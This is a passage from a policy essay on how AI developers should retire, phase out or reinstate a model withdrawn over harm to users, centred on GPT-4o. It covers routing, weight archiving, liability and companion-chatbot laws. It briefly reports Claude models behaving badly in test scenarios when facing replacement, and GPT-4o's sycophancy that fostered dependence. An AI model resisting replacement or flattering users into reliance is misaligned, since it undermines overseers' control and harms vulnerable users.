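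Customers who want dedicated capacity (computers reserved for them) after a model's shutdown date have to ask OpenAI's sales team. This is sensible for an ordinary retirement, since the customer covers the cost. But the policy doesn't exclude models withdrawn for safety reasons, so OpenAI could keep selling a hazardous model to anyone who could afford it. A company could fix this by adding a sentence saying that the offer doesn't apply to models it has withdrawn because of harm.

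How long a phase-out should last depends on what people can do with the time. The FDA refused a wind-down for Makena because patients would have gained nothing from it, whereas Amylyx let existing patients continue with a drug that was useless but fairly harmless. GPT-4o's users got only 15 days, and could have used a few more weeks to save their conversations, test a successor on the tasks they cared about and, in some cases, find a person to talk to. A longer phase-out also exposes users to the model's risks for longer, so the developer should have routing or similar protection in place throughout.

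A fixed date is easy to enforce, but campaigners will reasonably test whether the company will keep to it. OpenAI has already reversed itself once. Users would learn from each further extension that protest works, and they would find the next date harder to believe.

### A successor with adjustable tone

OpenAI's solution was to offer GPT-4o's warmth in its newer models. Users can pick a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* interpreted this as an attempt to have users change settings instead of switching models.

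This setting is inexpensive, reaches everybody and needs no identity check. It should satisfy people who found the successor a little cold, but no setting could satisfy someone who believes that a particular companion existed only in GPT-4o.

Whether a successor with adjustable warmth is safer than GPT-4o depends on what made GPT-4o dangerous. If the problem was that GPT-4o failed to notice crises, a warm successor that notices them is a clear improvement. If the warmth itself made users dependent, they can recreate the danger by turning the warmth up. OpenAI could find out by running its tests for delusion and emotional reliance with every setting at its warmest, including in long conversations. Passing only in the default tone isn't enough, because the people who miss GPT-4o are the most likely to change the settings.

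### Keeping the weights without serving the model

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models and gave several reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic also thinks models may have preferences that matter morally, though it calls this its most speculative reason.

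Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records its answers about its own use and about future models. Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model, and Anthropic then published a guide to moving between models. The guide was useful, though the idea didn't require an interview. Opus 3 asked for somewhere to publish its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, and staff check each essay before posting it.

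Anthropic has not promised to keep any other model available as it has Opus 3. The company calls storing models a low-cost first step. Storing a model withdrawn over harm also exposes nobody to the danger. The developer can bring the model back if better evidence later shows that the danger was small or that a new safeguard removes it.

Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and said it would wind down its platform if it couldn't find a buyer (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Anthropic is a far larger business, but it could strengthen its promise by stating what will happen to the weights if it fails or is bought. An outside archive could hold a copy under the same conditions.

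Campaigners want more than a file they can't use. BlueBeba, the supporter behind October's archiving proposal, complained that OpenAI considers GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away for ever (量子位). Those two judgments are compatible, because a company can have no further commercial use for a model and still have good reason not to give it to everyone.

### Publishing the weights

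Publishing GPT-4o's weights would give campaigners nearly everything they want. They could run the model without rerouting, price rises or another retirement date, and keep their conversations on their own machines. OpenAI promotes open-weight models for institutions that can't let their data leave the country. Scientists could examine GPT-4o without OpenAI's permission, which matters because OpenAI is defending lawsuits about the model.

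*Open Source GPT-4o* points out that Elon Musk's xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025, and argues that only a wish for control prevents OpenAI from doing the same. It also argues that GPT-4o would add little to what a criminal can do, because capable open models already exist. That is probably true for cyberattacks, where much stronger models are now available.

xAI's releases show that a company can publish an old model, but they are less convincing as evidence about harm to users, because there was no comparable movement of people attached to Grok-1. If GPT-4o were public, people who are already strongly attached to it could use it without any of the protections OpenAI has added since 2025.

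Most of them couldn't run it at home, either. The same organisers estimate that GPT-4o has between 200 and 500 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Even heavily compressed to half a byte each, these would take up 100 to 250 gigabytes, more memory than almost any home computer has. Ordinary users would therefore have to rent the model from whoever chose to host it. Some hosts would be responsible, but others would be like the sites the Bureau investigated, which already compete for people that stricter companies have turned away.

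*Save GPT-4o* proposes a non-commercial licence, which would deter large companies but not a developer working alone under a false name. The "appropriate safety measures" that the petition requests would not stop such a developer either, because anyone with the weights can train them out.

OpenAI could not undo a release of GPT-4o's weights. It could delete its own download page, but not the copies that other people had made, and modified versions under new names would be hard to recognise. If researchers then discovered that GPT-4o was much more dangerous than anyone had thought, they could only warn people. If OpenAI keeps the weights private and that turns out to be a mistake, it can still release them later.

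A campaigner could fairly object that "not yet" may become "never" if OpenAI never reviews its decision. OpenAI could address this by setting a date to review the decision and naming the tests a model would have to pass, including tests with its safeguards removed.

### Which designs survive?

| Design | Harm it reduces | Easiest way round it | Main cost | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
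| Legacy access for paying adults | Harm to children, if age checks work | A parent's card | Income from dependent users | Only where the problem is expense |
| Existing users only | New attachments | Shared accounts | Leaves the most attached exposed | As the first stage of a phase-out |
| Safety routing | Bad replies in a crisis | Disguised wording | Interrupts harmless chats | Yes, if visible and measured |
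| Age checks | Harm to children | False birthday, another site | Privacy, misjudged adults | Yes, for children only |
| Time limits | Slow growth of reliance | Second account, another chatbot | Interrupts long but harmless work | Promising but untested |
| Supply through clinicians | Unnoticed decline | A compliant clinician | Excludes most users | Not yet |
| Supply to researchers | Exposure of the public | Private use by a researcher | Gives ordinary users nothing | Yes |
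| API-only access | Casual exposure | Home-made apps | Loses the app's protections | Briefly, for business software |
| Fixed phase-out | Shock of sudden loss | Pressure for extensions | Prolongs exposure | Yes, with protection meanwhile |
| Successor with adjustable tone | Failures specific to the old model | Turning the warmth up | Doesn't replace a companion | Yes, if safe at its warmest |
| Keeping the weights unserved | Everyone's exposure | Theft | Gives users nothing now | Yes |
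| Publishing the weights | None | No restriction to evade | Nobody can reverse it | No, for a model withdrawn over harm |

The designs that hold up best would work better together. For GPT-4o in early 2026, OpenAI could have closed the model to new users, checked that the remaining users were adults, and announced an end date about three months away. During those months it could have kept routing sensitive messages to another model, with a notice in the chat each time, and lowered a daily limit on personal conversation. Afterwards it could have kept the weights and let approved researchers use them.

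The most attached users would dislike this arrangement, and some would say that GPT-4o with a router and a time limit isn't the model they asked for. They would be partly right. But someone who used it to plan housework or interpret a manager's e-mails would lose very little, and would have three months to test whether a successor could do the same job. Some people would still leave for a worse site. Fewer should do so after a gradual reduction with help finding alternatives than after a sudden ban, but nobody has tested this.

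OpenAI would have had to keep an old model running and protected for perhaps a few hundred thousand people for another two and a half months. That would have been a modest expense for a company that kept GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT four months longer than GPT-4o.

Much of this would be wrong for a model that endangers other people. Existing users of a model that can break into hospitals have no special claim to keep it, and a three-month phase-out would warn attackers well before they lost access. Giving vetted defenders access still makes sense, as does keeping the weights, though a stolen copy, like a published one, could never be withdrawn. Anthropic will have to protect Fable 5's weights from theft for as long as the company exists, because it has promised to keep them that long.

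## How should a lab decide, and what should it tell the campaigners?

Some users will want a withdrawn model back even after a careful phase-out. The developer can refuse regardless of their arguments, let adults decide for themselves whether to use it, bring it back if something important has changed, or publish the weights and leave the choice to whoever downloads them.

### Never reverse under pressure

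To Vima reports that Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, thinks the company should have acted faster because it knew GPT-4o was dangerous. Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project called the February retirement overdue. If they are right, OpenAI's mistake was to restore the model in August 2025. A petition with 20,000 signatures shows that many people want a model, but it doesn't improve the model's answers to a suicidal teenager.

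Consistent refusal might also discourage later campaigns. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the power to concede, because the other side then has less reason to keep pushing. Refusal may be kinder than vague encouragement, too, because people seem to move on more easily when they think the loss of a companion is final.

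Some evidence supports the worry that yielding invites more campaigns. After OpenAI gave way in August 2025, users campaigned for GPT-4o again, then for GPT-5.1 and the old voice mode. But users of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models have protested as well, so OpenAI's concession can't be the whole explanation. The developer's reason for giving way also matters. Restoring a model because of angry posts encourages more of them, while restoring it because a user found a mistake in the developer's safety tests encourages users to check those tests, which is useful.

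A policy of never yielding is risky because developers make mistakes, and a company anxious not to look weak may ignore good evidence because campaigners found it. Pressure should not count for or against bringing a model back.

### Let informed adults choose

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). She thinks adults should be able to buy most drugs without a prescription. In her view, regulators should inform patients instead of restricting their choices, because patients know best what they value. On this view, OpenAI should publish GPT-4o's test results and let adults decide whether to use it.

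Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him manage chronic pain. "Getting rid of it is evil," he said. He could be wrong about what saved him, but if he is right, then to protect other people who use the model differently, OpenAI took away something that kept him alive. OpenAI endorsed "treating adults like adults" in its retirement notice, so it accepts part of the argument.

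Campaigners often accuse developers of paternalism. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum about Gemini 2.5 Pro, objects to the idea that users "don't know what's good for them". That complaint is fair against a company that treats every attached user as ill, but it is a weaker argument that the company must keep supplying the model. Mill's objection to paternalism was about coercion, and a shopkeeper who stops selling cigarettes because they kill people has not coerced anyone.

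Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends paternalism on the grounds that people predictably choose bad means to their own goals, so a ban can help them get what they want. For example, a lonely man might talk to GPT-4o because he wants company and end up with fewer friends. But Conly's argument only works if a ban does more good than harm, and nobody has shown that for GPT-4o.

Consent is a harder problem. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg defended the milder view that we may stop someone from taking a risk if the choice isn't really voluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Mill's example was a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander may pull him back, but should let him cross if the man knows about the danger and still wants to.

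A chatbot, unlike a bridge, can influence the person deciding whether to use it. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This is a good reason to give less weight to some users' consent, though attachment alone doesn't invalidate it. OpenAI can't reliably detect delusion or compulsive use, so access based on consent would include some people whose consent means very little.

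### Reinstate only on new evidence or new safeguards

David Sacks, the White House adviser, took this position on Fable 5 when he said it could return once Anthropic had fixed the reported weakness. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin made a more general case in 1997, writing about health insurers that refuse to pay for a treatment. They argued that patients will never all agree on what to fund, but a refusal can still be legitimate if the insurer publishes its reasons, relies on reasons that fair-minded people would think relevant, hears appeals, and revises its decision in light of new evidence or arguments. They added that someone must make sure the insurer does these things.

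Under this rule, campaigners need new evidence rather than another 10,000 signatures. A trial in which people using GPT-4o fared no worse than people using its successor would count, as would clinicians' findings that a better router caught nearly all the dangerous conversations.

A developer could abuse the rule by setting a standard nobody can meet, as officials reportedly did when they asked Anthropic for safeguards that no one could bypass. The developer also holds most of the data, and outsiders cannot collect more once the model is off. Giving independent researchers access would reduce both problems. Even with these problems, the rule is the best of the four policies because it lets the developer correct a mistaken withdrawal without rewarding the loudest protesters.

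### Release the weights

The opensource4o coalition and other campaigners want OpenAI to give up the decision altogether. Some work in AI policy supports them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics of open models should measure marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do. They also thought openness would let more people, not just a few companies, decide what models may do.

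Releasing GPT-4o would probably add little risk for outsiders, but it could expose #keep4o users to a danger that other companion chatbots don't pose, because these users are attached to this model in particular.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that a developer can't take back access to an open model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) recommends looking for other ways to get the benefits of openness when a model is too risky to publish. Archiving GPT-4o's weights and giving researchers access would provide some of those benefits and keep the decision reversible.

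### How much harm would keeping GPT-4o do?

The expected extra harm of keeping an old model equals the number of users, times the share who have high-risk conversations, times the difference between the old and new models' rates of unsafe replies.

ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency* gives the usual press estimate of 800,000 GPT-4o users. That figure comes from applying OpenAI's daily share to a weekly total, so it is only rough. If these users resembled other ChatGPT users, then at OpenAI's weekly rates, 560 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations each week, 1,200 would discuss suicidal plans, and 1,200 would show heightened attachment.

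OpenAI has not published the third input. Its clinicians found reductions in bad replies of between 39% and 52%, but those figures don't measure how often GPT-4o failed. If it failed one high-risk user in ten, the successor would fail four to five fewer in every hundred, and keeping GPT-4o would expose about 135 more people a week to an unsafe reply. The true total would be slightly lower because some people belong to more than one group.

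| Users | Share at high risk | GPT-4o's failure rate | Extra people given an unsafe reply each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | As for all of ChatGPT | 1% | 2 |
| 100,000 | As for all of ChatGPT | 10% | 17 |
| 800,000 | As for all of ChatGPT | 10% | 135 |
| 800,000 | As for all of ChatGPT | 50% | 670 |
| 800,000 | Ten times higher | 10% | 1,350 |
| 800,000 | Ten times higher | 50% | 6,700 |

The last two rows are less far-fetched than they look, given how attached the remaining GPT-4o users probably were.

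The choice of successor could change the answer. OpenAI's clinicians compared GPT-4o with the October GPT-5, but by February 2026 users were moving to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card* reports that the October GPT-5 gave unsafe replies in 5.6% of a set of hard mental-health tests, while the everyday version of GPT-5.1 did so in 11.7%. If GPT-5.2 also did worse than the October model, its advantage over GPT-4o may have been much smaller, or zero. OpenAI should have published a direct comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

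Routing would lower all these figures. If the router caught 80% of dangerous conversations and sent them to a model as safe as the successor, the figure of 135 would fall to 27.

### Setting that against the harm of removal

Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who is attached to her own GPT-4o persona, told the Journal that the distress caused by removal could lead to suicides. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that healthy users might be fine, but that others could grieve as they would for a friend because they were "losing their support system" (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Nobody knows how many people a sudden removal seriously injures. If the rate were one in 100,000, that would be eight of the 800,000.

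Keeping GPT-4o without routing would produce 135 extra unsafe replies a week, or about 7,000 a year. Most would not injure anyone. The table below shows how the comparison changes with the chance that an unsafe reply injures someone.

| Chance that an unsafe reply causes serious injury | Expected injuries from keeping GPT-4o for a year | Time needed to exceed eight injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 | About six weeks |
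| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | Just over a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | More than eleven years |

The decision depends mainly on how often an unsafe reply leads to serious injury, compared with how often suddenly losing the model does. No one has measured either rate. The number of users, which journalists argued about, hardly matters, because doubling it doubles the harm from either choice.

The calculation leaves out people like Estrella, whom GPT-4o may have protected, and conversations in which GPT-4o gives safer advice than its successor. It also leaves out dependence that builds up even though no single reply is bad.

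OpenAI would have had to retire GPT-4o at some point, so keeping it would mostly have postponed the loss. The question was therefore whether a longer phase-out would have made the loss easier. Ten more weeks with a router that caught 80% of dangerous conversations would have led to about 270 extra unsafe replies. If one in 1,000 of those caused a serious injury, the delay would cause about a quarter of an injury on average, and would be worth it if better preparation prevented even one of the eight. If one in 100 did, the delay would cause almost three injuries on average and be much harder to defend.

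### Could a developer be liable for bringing a model back?

Reinstating a model with a known hazard would probably weaken a developer's position in court, especially in California, where many of the private cases against OpenAI are. The state's Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Judges and juries can consider whether a safer design was feasible. A successor that handles crises better is an obvious candidate, though OpenAI could reply that the successor lacked the warmth users valued.

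It is still unclear how far product law covers chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI go ahead, but Character.AI and Google settled a group of suits the following January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Those settlements leave no ruling for later cases to follow.

Reversing a withdrawal also makes it harder for the developer to claim it didn't know of the danger. California allows punitive damages when a company consciously disregards people's safety. Plaintiffs usually have to establish what managers knew from e-mails and witnesses. Bernard and Hendrix describe how the states suing OpenAI rely partly on whistleblowers who say it had reason to know of the dangers. If a company withdraws a model for safety reasons and then restores it unchanged, its own stated reasons for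 the withdrawal provide much of that evidence.

This gives lawyers a reason to prefer a vague retirement notice. California generally stops plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence. But its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not apply to strict liability, where a plaintiff need not prove carelessness, so a jury in such a case might hear about the withdrawal. Hiding the reason is also risky, because internal discussions tend to come out in litigation, and a misleading notice would help anyone suing the company for deceiving consumers.

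New safeguards, with records showing that they work, would be a much better defence than a user waiver. Sellers generally can't use a waiver to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer with a defective product, and California does not enforce waivers of liability for fraud or wilful injury. A waiver also can't bind a stranger whom the user later hurts.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

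Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for recognising suicidal users and directing them to help.

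ChatGPT may fall under several of these state laws even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. Five states' laws cover nearly any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains that California and Washington look at whether a system can sustain a humanlike relationship. GPT-4o can plainly sustain one.

| Law | Main requirements relevant to bringing back a model like GPT-4o | Consequences of a breach |
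|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | Crisis procedure; break reminders for users known to be minors | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Further intervention if a user remains suicidal; no simulated emotional dependence with minors | The same |
| Washington, from January 2027 | With minors, no excessive praise, discouraging of breaks or promotion of isolation | Users can sue under consumer law |
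| New York's new law, from January 2027 | With minors, no flattery, claims of real emotion or encouragement of secrecy | The attorney general can seek damages or a shutdown of the chatbot |

New York's governor signed that last law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The state's older law already allowed penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The new law requires providers to offer several ways of checking age, including one that doesn't need government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The word "flattery" could cause trouble for any chatbot, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined.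 But a developer that knowingly restored a sycophantic model and let New York teenagers use it would be taking a large risk.

California passed further laws in September that require developers to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. The package also includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Colorado's attorney general has proposed considering a provider's testing, monitoring and record-keeping when judging whether it took reasonable measures. A developer planning to reinstate a model would do well to keep records of its testing and monitoring wherever it operates.

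These laws mostly protect children and people in crisis. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that no American statute is dedicated to stopping companies from making adults dependent. Tobey and colleagues list no duty to give users notice before withdrawing a chatbot.

Since 15 July 2026, China has required providers of humanlike companion services to avoid inducing dependence in users of any age. Providers must also let users copy their chat history, handle complaints within set times and give advance notice before ending a service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The maximum fine is about $30,000, which is very small for a large AI company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

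The first results show that a rule meant to prevent dependence can hurt users who are already dependent. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest chatbot apps, gave only ten days' notice that they would close their custom characters when the rules took effect. Some users had modelled characters on dead relatives and were now mourning them a second time. A duty to give notice should therefore specify a minimum number of days.

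### Do developers' safety policies cover reinstatement?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a current rule on when a model withdrawn for harming its users may return. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises not to deploy models that are highly capable in these areas until it has sufficient safeguards, and this presumably applies to re-releases too. But the framework does not track emotional reliance. Its first version tracked persuasion, which is at least related, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, the same month as the sycophantic update.

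OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a little closer because it covers harmful manipulation and incident response (OpenAI, 2026), but the company's summary does not mention reinstatement.

Anthropic used to have a rule of this kind for catastrophic risks. The policy it adopted in May 2025 had a section on restricting deployment, which allowed the company to withdraw a model it couldn't make safe enough by other means and redeploy it once it met the required standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has sections on risk reports, outside review and governance, but none on withdrawal or return.

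OpenAI said in August that it was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI could use the revision to cover emotional reliance and add a short rule on reinstating withdrawn models.

### A procedure for deciding

A developer should write its rule before a protest starts, because a standard invented during one will look like an excuse. The rule could adapt the conditions that Daniels and Sabin proposed for insurers.

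The developer should first write down its real reason for withdrawing the model. If it has several, it should give them all and say which would have been enough alone. OpenAI could have said in January 2026 that GPT-4o was little used, costly to maintain and worse than newer models at handling people in danger. Users could then have disputed the actual reasons for withdrawing it.

The lab should publish the evidence at the same time. This should include failure rates as well as percentage improvements, results for the successor that users will actually get, and how often the router misses a dangerous message. The lab can withhold details that would help an attacker or identify a patient, but little of the important evidence about GPT-4o would have done either.

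The lab should then decide what evidence would justify bringing the model back. For GPT-4o, OpenAI might have required a blind comparison in which clinicians found GPT-4o with routing no worse than its successor, including in very long conversations. It would have needed to decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate and how many conversations to include. A lab should also set a review date, perhaps six months after the withdrawal.

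The people who decide should hear from users whom the model harmed as well as from campaigners. The developer should seek out the people harmed, cover their costs and let them speak privately. Families who are suing will probably refuse to talk to OpenAI, but it could ask an independent body to interview them. A survey of randomly chosen users would add the views of people who never missed the model.

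Financial incentives can bias a lab towards keeping a model or withdrawing it. In August 2025 OpenAI had subscribers to win back, and by February it could save money by switching off a model few people used. The decision should therefore belong to people whose pay and targets don't depend on subscriptions, daily use or computing costs. OpenAI already has a well-being council, which includes the Georgia Tech researcher Munmun De Choudhury, and consulted it about supporting users who are attached to a model. It could ask the council to publish a recommendation on the withdrawal, and agree to explain in writing if it decides otherwise.

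Finally, the developer should give written reasons that address the campaigners' best arguments, as the FDA does after a hearing. A few pages would be enough. If the campaigners are right about something, such as inadequate notice, the developer should say so, even if the model stays withdrawn.

### When to act first

A developer should suspend a model immediately, without going through these steps first, if it has credible evidence of grave harm that could happen within days and a narrower step, such as routing or blocking one kind of request, would not prevent it. Examples would include a model that has begun giving attackers working access to hospital systems, or an update that regularly encouraged suicide.

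OpenAI was right to reverse the sycophantic update in April 2025 without consulting anyone. The previous version was ready, users lost very little, and each day of delay would have exposed hundreds of millions of people to a fault the company had already confirmed. But the danger did not require the 15-day deadline OpenAI set for GPT-4o in January 2026, because the company had known about the model's weaknesses for months and had a router in place.

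After an emergency suspension, the developer should quickly do what it would normally have done beforehand. It could publish a short explanation within a day or two and the main evidence within a month, then decide whether to make the suspension permanent. If it can't produce the evidence by then, it should bring the model back or explain why not. In an emergency involving emotional reliance, it should also have crisis support ready before it switches the model off, because losing the model abruptly is dangerous too.

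### What to tell the campaigners

For GPT-4o, a frank notice early in 2026 might have read like this:

> GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT on 30 April. In difficult test conversations about suicide, clinicians found that a newer model gave about half as many bad answers as GPT-4o. We don't know how many people GPT-4o has harmed, and we know many of you feel it helped you. We won't extend the date, but we will review the decision in October. You can read here which tests GPT-4o would have to pass to return. Until April you can use both models side by side and download your conversations. If this is hard for you, there are people you can talk to today.

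OpenAI's lawyers would probably dislike the second and third sentences, but those sentences would have told users much more than the actual notice did. In that notice, OpenAI acknowledged that losing the model would "feel frustrating" and promised to be clear about "what's changing and when", but did not mention harm.

A reply that deals only with feelings will also miss much of what campaigners are asking. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, a campaign website, classed 44% of 41,085 posts with a clear theme as being about the company's power and its decisions to retire models. The campaign has an obvious interest in that finding, but it fits what Lai found in the first days of the protest, when one user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Someone who complains about lost choice needs an answer about choice, and would be insulted to get only advice on coping.

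Help with moving to a new model should start from the tasks people used the old one for. Before the old model is withdrawn, a user could pick five conversations that mattered to them and run the same requests through both models. The developer could then suggest settings or instructions that make the new model behave more like the old one, and ask users to report what it still does worse. The developer should not tell users that the new model is the same companion, because many will find that false and some will find it cruel.

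Users should also be able to download their conversations, saved memories and custom instructions in a form that other programs can read. ChatGPT already has an export function. Well before the deadline, the notice should explain how to use it. The notice should also warn users that some companion sites have weak privacy and few safeguards, since an export makes it easier to give these sites years of intimate conversation.

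People in distress need a human to talk to. A link to a crisis line is essential but won't suit someone who is grieving and in no immediate danger. The developer could pay an independent counselling service for a few months, and ask it not to pass on what callers say. The developer should also consider the date of the withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o the day before Valentine's Day, and users with romantic attachments to the model took the timing as a cruel joke. It was probably an oversight, and moving the date by a week would have avoided the offence.

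Staff should not mock the campaigners. When an OpenAI employee wrote that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon, he gave users a reason to think that the company despised them and that its talk of safety was a pretext. People who expect ridicule are less likely to ask for help or admit that a model has harmed them, so the developer loses information it needs. A plaintiff's lawyer could also quote a post calling the model "insufficiently aligned" as evidence of what the company knew. Employees should be free to criticise a model, but they can do so without celebrating its loss while users are grieving.

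The developer should then promise only what it controls. OpenAI took "plenty of notice" to mean 15 days, but its customers presumably expected much longer. "At least 90 days, unless we find an urgent danger" would be harder to misunderstand. Hopeful users will remember an offhand "yes" long after the company has forgotten it, so executives should use the same wording in interviews and livestreams.
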